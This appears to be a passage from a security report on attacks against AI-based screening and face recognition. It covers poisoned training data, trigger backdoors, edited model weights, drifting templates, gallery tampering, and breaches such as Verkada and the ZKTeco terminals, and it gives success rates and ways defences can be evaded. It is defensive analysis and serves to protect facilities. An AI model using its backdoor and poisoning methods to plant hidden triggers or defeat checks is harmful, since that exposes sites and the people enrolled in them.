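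It does show why a buyer needs the ordinary miss rate first. The effect of an attack is

miss rate with the attack − miss rate with ordinary items

both measured at the same sensitivity. If a scanner misses 35 of 100 disguised knives, the disguise may look effective. If it also misses 30 of 100 undisguised knives, the difference could easily be chance, and an attacker hardly needs a disguise. A test should report false alarms as well.

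The number of weapons confiscated is not enough to calculate a scanner's miss rate. NBC Chicago reports that scanners in one Illinois school district found five knives and repeatedly flagged laptops. Judging how well the scanners detect knives would also require knowing how many they missed.

### Several views, random searches and covert tests

A scanner with several views is harder to attack because an object that misleads the detector from one angle may not mislead it from another. As with two cameras, the benefit is smaller if an object that misleads the detector in one view also tends to mislead it in the others.

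CT reconstructs the bag in three dimensions, which separates objects that overlap in a flat image. Uniting Aviation's *Reimagining airport security* describes software that lets an operator remove a laptop from the picture to see what is behind it. The X-Adv measurements come from flat images, so they can't be used to estimate how a CT system would perform under attack. CT still relies on software to interpret the reconstructed image, so it needs its own attack tests.

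Random manual search does not depend on the software. If staff open 5% of cleared bags and find 90% of the prohibited items in them, an attacker who has deceived the scanner has a 4.5% chance of being caught on a single attempt and a 37% chance over ten independent attempts. The searches also help measure what the software misses. If staff find five prohibited items in 50,000 random searches, about one cleared bag in 10,000 contains one, or slightly more if the searchers overlook some.

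Operators need tests too, partly because people detect fewer threats when threats are rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a common remedy: software inserts pre-recorded images of threats into images of real bags and gives operators feedback on their performance. A site that uses highlighting should leave some of these threats unmarked, so that operators practise finding what the highlighting misses.

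Projected threat images mainly test the operator. A covert test, in which someone carries a real test item through the checkpoint without warning the staff, tests the scanner, software, operator and search together. Covert tests are particularly important with alarm-only screening, because an operator cannot find a projected threat in an image that never reaches the screen.

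## Poisoned training data, backdoored models and corrupted templates

An attacker can also change what the system has learned or stored without touching the sensor. The four targets are the images used to train a network, the finished model file, templates that update automatically, and the gallery or watchlist with which the system compares faces. The tampering may happen months before anyone walks up to the gate, and it keeps working until someone finds it.

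### How a few images teach a false rule

To plant a backdoor through data poisoning, the attacker adds training images in which different people wear the same object or pattern, called the trigger, and labels them all as one person. The faces have nothing else in common, so the easiest way for the network to fit these images is to link the trigger to that name. In a toy model, the score for employee 7 is

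s = r + w × t

where r is how closely the face resembles employee 7, t is 1 if the trigger is in the picture and 0 if it isn't, and w is a weight that training adjusts. The false labels tell the network that a stranger with r = 0.1 should score high, so training raises w, say to 0.8. The stranger then scores 0.9 with the trigger and still 0.1 without it. In ordinary test images t is 0, so w makes no difference and an accuracy test gives the same result as before.

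In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues linked a pattern to a name with a success rate above 90%, using about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 training images. Five were enough if the attacker only needed the network to accept variations of a single picture. The attacker knew neither the model nor the other training images, so one dishonest member of a data collection team could carry out the attack.

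Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used seven everyday objects as triggers and photographed ten volunteers with and without them. On one network, six of the objects worked 98 to 100% of the time. The seventh worked 69% of the time, because the network gave little weight to the part of the picture where it appeared. The attacks required poisoning 15 to 25% of the training images, far more than Chen's. They barely affected ordinary accuracy on the first network, but on the other two, several triggers cut it from 99 or 100% to between 90 and 94%. Wenger and colleagues call the effect negligible, but an owner testing with clean photographs would probably notice a drop of that size.

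### Networks that have to recognise strangers

Wenger's networks chose among a fixed list of names. A deployed system compares embeddings instead, so a backdoor cannot simply make it output a false name. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that the older backdoors perform poorly in this setting. They got theirs to work by also changing the formula that training minimises, which requires control of the training process.

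Poisoned training data alone can plant a backdoor in a face recognition network. In *SoK*, a study from the French company Thales and the research institute Inria, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) trained networks on poisoned data so that a trigger pulls any face into one region of the embedding space. Two strangers wearing the trigger then match each other. An insider can exploit this by enrolling while wearing the trigger, so that any outsider who wears it later matches the insider's template. A version that needed no insider, in which the trigger would match many enrolled people at once, succeeded at most 15.2% of the time.

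In one test, the backdoor worked at least 99.5% of the time when 0.05% of the training images carried the trigger, but at most 4.2% of the time when only 0.01% did. Le Roux and colleagues attribute this to training in batches of 1,024 images. At 0.01%, only about one batch in ten contains a poisoned image, and the network seems to lose its learned response to the trigger between those batches.

This suggests an easy defence, which Le Roux and colleagues recommend: train on many identities and cap the number of images of each. In a training set of 5.8 million images, like one of ArcFace's, 0.05% is 2,900 images under a single name, while the average person has 68. A cap of 500 would limit one poisoned identity to 0.009% of the set, which is below the share at which the attack failed. An attacker might respond by spreading the images over several names, and the experiment doesn't show whether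 that would work.

### One corrupted part in a whole pipeline

A face with a trigger still has to get through every step of the system. Le Roux and colleagues tested 20 combinations of face detector, presentation attack detection (PAD) and recogniser, corrupting one network at a time, and measured

survival rate = share detected × share passed as live × share matched

The table shows four results for one combination. In each case, two different people carry the same trigger.

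| Corrupted network and trigger | Detected | Passed as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector, pattern over the face | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| PAD, pattern over the face | 94% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| Recogniser, pattern over the face | 94% | 79% | 95% | 71% |
| Recogniser, small patch | 99% | 21% | 98% | 20% |

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoored network is enough to compromise the system, and the table supports this. In the second row, however, the recogniser is clean and still matched 90% of pairs of different people. A pattern over the whole face apparently makes strangers look alike to an ordinary network, and corrupting the recogniser only raised the figure to 95%. With the small patch, a clean recogniser matched 3% of pairs and a corrupted one 98%, so the backdoor caused nearly all of those matches.

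*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack in which an insider enrols wearing an optimised pattern, and anyone who later wears the same pattern matches that enrolment. The attack doesn't require corrupting a network. When Le Roux and colleagues rebuilt it, it survived the pipeline 24% of the time, slightly more often than the small-patch backdoor. Much of the danger therefore comes from careless enrolment. Photographing staff under supervision, with nothing on their faces, stops this attack and most of those in the table, and it also stops morphs.

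An attack through a corrupted PAD network is the exception, because it needs no insider. The attacker can show a printed photograph of any employee with the trigger added, and an uncorrupted recogniser will usually accept it. When tested alone, both PAD networks passed at least 99.9% of prints and replays that carried the trigger. Inside the pipeline, the share ranged from 7% to 98% depending on the trigger, probably because cropping and aligning the face damaged some triggers. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) notes that little research covers this target.

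Most of these triggers were added to photographs digitally. For a physical test, Le Roux and colleagues trained a recogniser to respond to a small object held in the hand and photographed ten people over two days. The attack made it through the pipeline for about 70% of picture pairs taken on the same day, but only about 20% of pairs taken on different days. An insider would normally enrol well before the outsider arrives, so 20% is the better estimate. Covering part of the object or drawing on it could also stop the attack. In an older test, reported in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021), training on simulated physical conditions raised the success rate from under 11% to 82%. Le Roux and colleagues used a similar technique, but it did not prevent the large drop in success between days.

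A corrupted face detector did better. It detected a printed pattern as a face, and two people who showed the same print matched each other more than 95% of the time. Anyone who looked at the enrolment picture would see that it contained no face.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger search is the best-known way to look for a backdoor in a trained network. The software looks for a small change that makes the network assign every image to the same identity, and an unusually small one suggests a backdoor. Wenger and colleagues tested a leading version on networks whose triggers were physical objects. It flagged 60% of the networks for one object, 10 to 30% for each of two others, and none for the remaining three. A real object covers more of the picture than the small digital patterns the method was built to find.

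They also tested a method that searches the training images for statistical outliers. It found only about 40% of the poisoned images, and retraining without them reduced the attack's success by less than 2%. More recent work addresses natural objects used as triggers. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) proposes a way to tell whether a network responds to such an object. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) uses a vision-language model to look for triggers and adds noise to neutralise them.

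Attackers also adapt to defences. *FIDA* (2026) describes a backdoor in a face network that evaded several of them, though so far only with digital triggers. A search that finds no backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

Defenders can also damage a backdoor without finding it, by pruning little-used parts of the network or training the network further on clean images. In a face recognition test in *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024), pruning cut an attack's success from 83% to 11% and further training cut it to 3%. These results overstate the protection, because the dataset had only 14 images per person and the network easily lost what it had learned. The paper also presents a method for making backdoors survive such cleaning, which is its main subject.

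Whoever trains the network has better options for stopping a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a network usually learns a poisoned identity faster than a clean one, because a trigger is simpler than a face. Every 500 batches, their defence removes the identity that the network currently recognises best, until it has removed ten. In five networks, this removed the poisoned identity early and eliminated the backdoor, while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. Losing nine or ten clean identities out of tens of thousands hardly matters. An attacker who knows about the defence could look for a trigger that the network learns more slowly.

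Checking images by hand can work well even when only a small share of them is poisoned. If 0.05% are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 images contains at least one poisoned image more than 99% of the time. With Chen's 50 in 600,000, the chance is about 57%. The reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned image, which is hard if the trigger is an ordinary object and easier if the label is plainly wrong.

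Provenance records, which log where each image came from and who labelled it, help only after a developer has found a poisoned image by other means. The developer can then use them to remove everything else from the same source.

### A model file with edited weights

An attacker who can edit the finished model doesn't need to poison its training data. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, changed only the last layer of a face recognition network so that it fails on chosen people. The backdoor responds to their faces rather than to a trigger they wear, so an attacker could use it even at a border where officers ask travellers to remove glasses and hats.

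The attack deletes the part of each embedding that identifies the chosen person. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, and two photographs of a wanted man give (0.98, 0.2, 0) and (0.98, −0.2, 0). Their similarity is 0.92. If the edited layer sets the first number to zero, the embeddings become (0, 0.2, 0) and (0, −0.2, 0), which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1. Two photographs of somebody else, at (0, 0.98, 0.2) and (0, 0.98, −0.2), still have a similarity of 0.92. With 512 numbers, removing one direction barely changes other people's similarity scores.

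Zehavi and colleagues hid ten celebrities in this way, one at a time. The network then failed to match two pictures of the same celebrity 97 to 98% of the time. A related edit, which merges two people, made the network accept Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person in 98.47% of comparisons. Accuracy on everyone else usually fell by less than 0.05%, so a standard accuracy test would give normal results. The attacker needs the model file and some photographs of the people to be hidden or merged, but no access to the site, its gallery or the training data.

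Developers often download a public network and fine-tune it, retraining its last layer for their own purpose. An edited model looks like a fine-tuned one, so an attacker could upload it as an improved version. Searching for a trigger won't expose the edit because there is no trigger. Zehavi and colleagues found that the edit removes one independent direction from the last layer's table of weights, but they also describe a variant that hides this trace.

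An owner can test for hidden people more directly by comparing five known photographs of each person on the watchlist. These give ten pairs per person, and an ordinary network should match nearly all of them. If the network fails to match almost all of one person's pairs, the model needs investigation. The test does not reveal a merge, because the owner doesn't know who the accomplice is. Running a second, independently sourced network should help detect both hidden people and merges, unless somebody has edited it too.

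Model files can also carry ordinary malware. Smith and Ingram's *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), written at the US Sandia National Laboratories, reports that investigators found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The files exploited a format that can run code when someone loads the model, and new files using the same weakness were still appearing a year later. Such files give an attacker control of a computer rather than making a network misrecognise one man, but they show that people upload hostile files where developers look for models.

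Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures or checksums, audits of outside contributions, and testing in an isolated environment. A signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it. The signature will still be valid if the supplier trained on poisoned data or fine-tuned a model that somebody had already edited.

Developers often compress a network so that it fits on a camera or other small device, and researchers have built backdoors that become active only after compression. The acceptance test should therefore use the version that runs on the device.

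### Templates that follow the attacker

As a face changes, its stored template gradually stops matching. Some systems handle this by learning from successful entries. Apple states that Face ID may keep a new capture after a successful match, use it for a limited number of further matches and then discard it. A release on SourceSecurity (2023) describes a door access control product that updates enrolled faces automatically, so staff need not enrol again. In an example from a version on SecurityInformed, an employee wears a new accessory and the system adds the new picture to their profile.

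An attacker can exploit this by getting the system to accept a series of faces that change gradually from the victim's towards their own. In a simplified example, faces are points on a line, with the victim at 0 and the attacker at 8. The system accepts any face within 4 of the template, and each accepted face moves the template a quarter of the way towards that face.

| Attacker shows | Template before | Template after |
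|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |

The template is now at 4, so the attacker's bare face at 8 gets in. The victim at 0 still gets in and notices nothing. In this example, the victim's next entry would pull the template back to 3 and shut the attacker out again, so the attack works best on someone who is away.

Some systems keep every accepted sample and compare a new face with the nearest one. Against these systems, the attacker has to show the sample at 4 only once, because the system stores it and a sample at 8 is within 4 of it. The victim's later entries don't remove the stored sample.

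Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic simulated the attack on 1,000 attacker-victim pairs in *Biometric Backdoors* (2019). The attacker had one photograph of the victim. To produce the intermediate faces, the researchers digitally added glasses with optimised patterns to the attacker's photographs. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The ranges below cover three recognition networks, with all stored samples weighted equally.

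| How the system compares a new face | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the nearest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a boundary learned from the samples | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The pattern matches the toy example. These figures are for an attacker who knows the network. When the attacker had to work on a different network, the success rate after ten attempts fell to around 15%, mostly because the system never accepted the intermediate faces. The simulation used no real glasses and had no PAD step, so both sets of figures are probably too high for a real door.

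Lovisotto and colleagues also propose a detector that measures the angle between consecutive template updates and flags pairs that point the same way. Poisoned samples all pull the template towards the attacker, while variation in a genuine user's samples is more scattered. The detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned sample. Its equal error rate was 5 to 8% for everyday changes taken together, and 11 to 15% for users who had put on glasses, because glasses also shift the embedding consistently.

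An error rate of 7% is low enough for deciding whether to store a sample but too high for calling a guard. If 500 employees each trigger one update a day, that rate produces 35 false flags daily. The system can skip those updates and wait for a better picture. Systems that use the nearest stored sample have a worse problem, because the detector needs two updates to compare, and by then the first has already given the attacker a 38 to 61% chance of success. The simulated attackers also tried only to minimize rejected samples and did not adapt their samples to this detector.

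Freezing the template ends the attack, but people then have to enrol again as they age. Orru, in a doctoral thesis on updating face templates, describes re-enrolment as the usual remedy in long-term use. It seems a small burden for a plant with a few hundred staff who renew their badges every few years anyway.

A site that wants automatic updates can ask for a badge or PIN before each one, or apply a stricter limit to updates than to entry. In the example, suppose the system stores only samples within 2 of the original enrolment. The system then admits no one further than 6 from that enrolment, so the attacker at 8 stays out. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that an employee who grows a beard may also fall outside a fixed limit like this.

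### One record in the gallery

Changing the gallery requires no knowledge of machine learning. The recogniser works exactly as designed and compares faces with the wrong list.

| Change to one record | List of people who may enter | Watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Add a person | A stranger gets in under an invented name | Guards stop an innocent person |
| Delete a person | An employee can't get in | A wanted person passes |
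| Swap the photograph | An intruder gets in as the employee, who can't | A wanted person passes, and the name is still on the list |
| Add a second photograph | The employee and the intruder both get in | Guards may stop an innocent person under the wanted person's name |

On a list of permitted people, an intruder's best option is to have their photograph added as a second image to an existing employee's record. The number of employees stays the same, nobody gets locked out and complains, and the entry log shows a familiar name. On a watchlist, swapping the photograph is harder to notice than deleting the record.

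A case from US airports shows how poorly the records behind a security check may be protected. According to Security Affairs, airline crew can skip passenger screening through the Known Crewmember programme, in which an officer checks on a laptop that the person still works for the airline. Smaller airlines managed their crew lists through an outside web service, FlyCASS. In 2024 the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that its login page passed visitors' input to the database without proper filtering. MITRE's *CVE-2024-8395* (2024), the public record of the flaw, confirms that outsiders could exploit it without an account.

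An intruder could log in as an airline's administrator and change employee data. According to Vulcan Cyber, a security company, the researchers added a fictional employee with a photograph, and the system approved this person for both checkpoint and cockpit access with no further check. They reported the flaw to the Department of Homeland Security. The database is a staff list that a human officer consults rather than a face gallery, and the researchers did not test the false record at a checkpoint. But a camera in the officer's place would have compared the traveller with whatever photograph the record contained.

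The defences are ordinary record-keeping controls. A second person approves each addition or change, and the system signs each record so that edits made directly in the database can be detected. Neither measure stops two colluding administrators, or one who has both sets of rights. Regularly comparing the records with a separate list, such as payroll, finds invented employees. To find altered photographs, the site can keep the original enrolment pictures on another system and automatically compare every record with them. Random spot checks work poorly, because checking 500 of 10,000 records has only a 5% chance of finding a single altered one. If a record holds several photographs, the recogniser can also compare them with one another, which should expose a second person's face.

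### Who could reach these data

The developer's data team, outside labellers and anyone who contributes to a public image collection can tamper with training data. In Chen's scenario, an insider secretly adds images to the training set of a company's own badge system, which is possible only if the company trains its own network. If a site buys a trained network, enrolling people doesn't change the network, so staff can't poison it that way. Someone who poisons a public collection can't control which developers use it or where their products are installed, and still needs a person on site with the trigger.

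The developer, anyone who hosts the model file, the installer and whoever maintains the equipment all have access to the file. Anyone who can stand at the camera repeatedly could try to corrupt a self-updating template, most obviously at an unattended door. The badge office, system administrators and anyone who steals one of their passwords can access the gallery.

Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker with access to the computers will usually find it more practical to use that access than to exploit the model's mathematics. Someone who can already edit the gallery would gain nothing from the considerable work of planting a backdoor. A backdoor becomes attractive when a site guards its gallery well but gets its models from outside, or when an attacker wants to reach many customers of one product.

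The documented cases fit this argument. The malicious files on Hugging Face and the flaw in FlyCASS were ordinary software weaknesses in systems that people used, whereas the success rates for poisoned training sets, edited weights and drifting templates come from researchers' experiments. Here too, discovered cases would be a poor guide to how often attacks happen. An owner with limited time should secure the gallery and supervise enrolment before paying for a trigger search.

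## What AI systems add to a facility's attack surface

When a guard checks badges against a printed list, an outsider can attack almost nothing from a distance. An intruder can borrow or forge a badge, bribe or distract the guard, or persuade someone in the office to add a name to the list. All of these methods require someone near the site, and most give access through one entrance for one shift.

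Suppose the site installs face recognition at the same entrance. The system adds networked cameras, a database of face templates and a server that compares faces. A cloud service lets managers watch several buildings at once. The supplier sends new versions of the recognition model, and its engineers log in remotely when something breaks. The table shows what an attacker who controlled each part could do.

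| Part | Read | Change | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with a badge list | Names on the list | Add a name | Distract the guard |
| Networked cameras | Live and stored video, including guards' routines | Replace the picture | Switch off cameras |
| Recognition server | Entry logs and match scores | Match threshold or door decisions | Shut down every door it serves |
| Template database | Templates and names of everyone enrolled | Who counts as enrolled | Lock out staff by deleting records |
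| Cloud service | Video and records from all connected sites | Settings at all of them | Cut off all of them |
| Model updates | The model's internals, useful for practising attacks | How the system recognises everyone | Hold back a security fix |
| Supplier's remote access | Whatever its engineers can see | Whatever they can adjust | Whatever they can switch off |

A stolen administrator password for the cloud service may work for every building the customer owns, at any hour and from any country. Stopping the system can also help an intruder, because the site then has to rely on a backup. If the backup is a guard who last checked badges by hand two years ago, the check is weaker than it was before the site bought the cameras.

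Facilities need to install updates quickly to fix security flaws, but they also need to test them first. *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026), a paper on networked industrial sensors at nuclear sites, notes that these devices need regular updates and remote management and often come from several suppliers. Strict approval procedures can delay security fixes. The same applies to cameras, and the problem is worse for face recognition because a new model version can change the false match rate at the old threshold. If a plant tests each version for three months, known flaws stay open for that long, but if it installs the version immediately, it doesn't know who will now be let in. Suppliers could ease this problem by shipping security fixes separately from new models.

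### A terminal on the wall

In June 2024, the security company Kaspersky (2024) reported 24 flaws in a face recognition terminal made by ZKTeco. Other companies sell the same hardware under their own names, so owners may not know they have one. Kaspersky says sites from offices and hospitals to chemical and nuclear plants use these terminals.

Some of the flaws let an attacker read any file on the terminal, including biometric data. Others let the attacker add a stranger's photograph to the database, or take full control of the device and use it to attack other computers on the network. The terminal also accepts QR codes in place of a face, and a flaw in how it handled them meant an intruder could get in without deceiving the face recognition.

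Kaspersky also describes how an attacker could download an employee's photograph from the terminal, print it and show it to the camera. This works only if the terminal's temperature check is off, so it is better to leave the check on. The company advises owners to put the terminals on a separate part of the network, replace default passwords and use QR codes as little as possible. When Kaspersky published the flaws, it did not know whether ZKTeco had issued patches.

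The findings come from Kaspersky's analysis, not from break-ins. Still, a terminal is usually mounted on the public side of a door, where anyone can touch it. A site can limit the damage by storing the templates on a computer inside the building and keeping the electronics that release the lock there too.

### Camera servers and cloud services

Large sites manage their cameras from a central server. In 2025 the security company Claroty disclosed four flaws in software from Axis, a major camera manufacturer. Claroty's *Turning Camera Surveillance on its Axis* explains that an attacker could, without logging in, run programs on the server that configures the cameras and on computers running the software that displays their pictures. An attacker who controlled the server would also control every camera connected to it, and Claroty found more than 6,500 servers exposing the vulnerable service,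 according to Security Management's *Latest Disclosure of Camera System Vulnerability Shows Evolution in Security Manufacturer’s Relationship*.

Axis had patches ready before the disclosure and knew of no attacks that used the flaws, but its cybersecurity manager guessed that fewer customers had installed the patches than should have.

A cloud service extends the same problem to many customers. In March 2021, intruders got into the platform of Verkada, which sells cameras and door access systems managed over the internet. Verkada's incident report, *Summary*, traces the breach to a misconfigured customer support server exposed to the internet. The intruders found administrator credentials there and used them to log into a tool that let support staff act as the customer.

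The intruders accessed the cameras or images of 97 Verkada customers and may have seen badge credentials at eight of these. Verkada's worst-case estimate is that they viewed 4,530 cameras through the support tool. The FTC's figure is more than 150,000 because it counts the cameras they could have viewed. The larger figure is more useful for assessing the attack surface, since only the intruders' interest and time limited how many cameras they viewed.

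The intruders also used Verkada's analytics to run 15 searches for images of people. In the worst case, they viewed each camera for an average of 11 minutes, or about 830 hours in total, far more than a few people could watch in a day. A search tool removes that limit by letting someone find out when a particular manager arrives without watching the lobby.

Graham-Cumming (2021), in *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack*, describes the breach at one Verkada customer, the internet company Cloudflare. Intruders first gained access about 27 hours before Verkada learned of the breach. They downloaded July 2020 recordings of Cloudflare's San Francisco lobby, which the company would normally have deleted after 30 days but had kept to investigate a theft. They got no further into Cloudflare's systems because the company gives no special trust to computers on its office network.

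Cloudflare responded by disconnecting the cameras at all its offices. This was sensible, but it means that even an attacker who is detected can get a site's cameras switched off. A site needs guards or other sensors ready for when the cameras are off.

The FTC alleged that Verkada had failed to require strong passwords, encrypt customer data adequately or set up secure network controls. The settlement requires a security programme with outside audits. It also includes a $2.95 million penalty, but the penalty was for unwanted marketing emails rather than the breach, so buyers have little reason to rely on fines to keep suppliers careful.

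### Suppliers, contractors and former staff

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, uses kiosks that compare a traveller's face with the photograph on their identity document. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an audit of these kiosks (OIG-26-27). According to *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026), the audit's main public finding was that the supplier could extract images of passports and driving licences without the TSA's knowledge.

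The supplier had this access while fixing faults and improving the software. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), a sharply critical account on a small news site, TSA had no policy on such access, no log of what data left the system and no way to confirm that the supplier deleted it. Without a log, neither TSA nor an auditor can show whether anyone misused the images. TSA accepted all three recommendations on this point, although one was still unresolved. According to Cope and Ladun's *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (2026), the inspector general's public summary describes the problem as a "significant weakness" in protecting passengers' data.

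An earlier review had stressed that the kiosks delete photographs after a match, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). The audit also found that routine deletion worked. A promise about routine operation doesn't cover what happens when an engineer opens the system for repair, so a buyer should ask how photographs are handled in both cases.

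Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020) describes an earlier, similar case at DHS, in which US Customs and Border Protection failed to protect 184,000 images of travellers before a 2019 breach. Some of the data, from a face recognition trial, ended up on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where criminals trade stolen data. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Blames CBP For Failing To Protect Biometric Data* reports that the agency had not used an encrypted device to protect the images.

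A second 2026 audit examined accounts across TSA's computer systems. TSA had not secured its privileged accounts, which have extensive rights, and did not consistently disable the accounts of people who had left, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*. The auditors blamed staff shortages and inadequate policies, among other causes. TSA has since introduced monthly access reviews. Customs and Border Protection had similar gaps, and FedScoop quotes the inspector general's warning that some of that agency's systems hold biometric information used at the border.

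### False pictures on a guard's screen

An attacker who controls a camera, its link or the display software can show guards an old recording of an empty corridor while an intruder walks through it. Unlike a patterned shirt, which hides its wearer only from software, the recording also deceives people. If the site uses the same stream for video analytics, alarm verification and recording, all three fail together, and investigators may have no footage of the intruder.

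The closest documented case involves a body scanner without machine learning. *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues, 2014) was the first independent security evaluation of the Rapiscan Secure 1000, an X-ray machine that US airports used from 2009 to 2013. The researchers altered its software so that the operator saw an "all-clear" image even when the machine had detected contraband (Patringenaru, 2014, *Researchers Find Security Flaws in Backscatter X-ray Scanners*). This could conceal every type of contraband, according to the team's own summary, RadSec's *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*. With an unaltered machine, someone hiding an object has to work around what the X-rays reveal.

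The team did this in a laboratory, and nobody is known to have done it at an airport. But the researchers had bought their scanner as government surplus, so an attacker could have bought one too and practised in private. Hovav Shacham, one of the researchers, said the designers seemed to have assumed that attackers would never get hold of one. An agency that sells old equipment should therefore check how closely it resembles the equipment still in use.

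El-Khatib and Madani describe a hypothetical attack on a nuclear facility that keeps false temperature or pressure readings within normal limits, so that operators delay their response. False video of an empty corridor would delay a guard in the same way. Video analytics does not help, because the software correctly detects nobody in the false picture.

Several checks can expose a replaced feed. If the camera signs each frame together with the time, the server can reject an old recording. If the camera can't do that, the site can switch on a corridor light at random moments and check that the picture changes. Software can also look for repeated frames, since sensor noise makes live frames differ slightly even when nothing moves. An attacker could add artificial noise to defeat this check. The simplest check is to compare the video with data from another system. For example, if a lock registers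 that a door opened while the video shows it shut, either the lock data or the video is wrong.

### Which faults come from AI

None of these cases required an adversarial pattern, poisoned training data or any knowledge of machine learning.

| Case | Fault | What AI added |
|---|---|---|
| ZKTeco terminals | Software that failed to check its input | A store of employees' biometric data at the door |
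| Axis servers | A way around the login | Nothing |
| Verkada | An exposed support server holding administrator credentials | A tool for finding people in video |
| TSA kiosks | No policy or log for the supplier's access | A reason to connect a camera and supplier software to identity documents |
| Body scanner | Software that an attacker could alter | Nothing |

The faults that come from AI are those that would remain at a site with perfect conventional security, where every password is strong, every server has the latest patch and every login leaves a record. Such a site would have none of the faults in the middle column of the table, but its recogniser could still accept a photograph or an optimised pattern. Its model could still contain a backdoor that nobody can read in the weights, and anyone who legitimately held a template could still rebuild a face from it.

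Some attacks use ordinary methods against the tools of AI developers. Smith and Ingram describe a case from late 2022 in which attackers published a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. The package collected usernames and files from the computers of people who installed it. This method works against any software project, but a site that buys a recognition product also depends on the code from many outside developers that goes into it.

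The table may make ordinary faults look more dominant than they are, because researchers and auditors have well-tested methods for finding exposed servers and missing logs but much weaker ones for finding a backdoor in a model.

### A face cannot be reissued

A site can cancel and replace a stolen badge, but an employee whose face template leaks keeps the same face for life and may also use it to enter other sites. The theft could go unnoticed because the data is small. At four bytes per number, a template of 512 numbers takes up about 2 kilobytes, so the templates of 10,000 employees fit in about 20 megabytes.

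The list of numbers in a face template contains enough information to rebuild a face that matches it. In principle, an attacker can run many public photographs through the same recogniser and train a second network to reconstruct the photographs from their templates. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* without knowing the recogniser's internals. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the rebuilt faces matched the photograph behind the template in 95% of comparisons, and a different photograph of the same person in 58%.

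The 95% figure better estimates the risk at the door whose database the thief copied, because that door still compares faces with the same template. The 58% figure is closer to the risk at another site, where the employee enrolled with a different picture. The study predates today's image generators, so both rates are probably higher now. The attacker still has to get the rebuilt face past presentation attack detection (PAD) or inject it behind the camera.

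Attackers often don't need to rebuild a face from a stolen template, because many systems keep the enrolment photograph beside it and many employees have pictures online. A stolen template adds little to what an attacker can already find on a company's chief executive, but it adds more for a night-shift technician with no public profile. A stolen database also shows which people can open which doors.

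Passwords have a standard protection that templates can't use. A server stores only a scrambled version, called a hash, and compares hashes. A hash changes completely if the input changes at all, and two images of one person never give exactly the same embedding, so their hashes would never match. Designers have several alternatives:

- **Encrypted storage** protects a stolen disk or backup. The server has to decrypt the templates to compare them, so an intruder who controls the running server can still read them.
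- **Comparison under encryption** uses mathematics that lets the server calculate a score without decrypting the template. Another computer holds the key. This takes more computing power, which matters most in a search of thousands of people.
- **Cancellable templates** pass every embedding through a secret transformation, which the site can replace after a theft.
- **Templates on cards** leave no central database to steal. Each employee carries their own, and the door makes a one-to-one comparison. The site gives up doors that open to a face alone.

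A rotation is the simplest transformation to illustrate. Suppose the toy embeddings are (0.6, 0.8) for the enrolled face and (0.8, 0.6) for the live face, which score 0.96. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which also score 0.96, so recognition works as before. If a thief copies the stored template (−0.8, 0.6), the site changes the rotation to 180 degrees. The live face then becomes (−0.8, −0.6) and scores only 0.28 against the stolen template.

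This works only while the rotation stays secret. A thief who steals both the template and the rotation can reverse the rotation, rebuild the face and use it against any later rotation, because the face hasn't changed. The international standard on protecting biometric information, ISO/IEC 24745, therefore calls for two protections besides renewal. Nobody should be able to recover the original biometric data from a protected template, or tell that templates in two databases belong to the same person.

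A face recognition model file can also reveal the faces of people in its training data. Smith and Ingram cite work that reconstructed recognisable faces from a model alone. If a site bought its model ready-made, those people usually have no connection to the site, but a company that trains a model on its own staff would expose its employees.

### More alarms than anyone can answer

Smith and Ingram list flooding a system with false positives as an attacker's aim in its own right. The attacker does not have to evade the detector, because the aim is to set off alerts. Someone outside the facility can trigger them at a fence, and someone who has broken into the network can lower the alert threshold.

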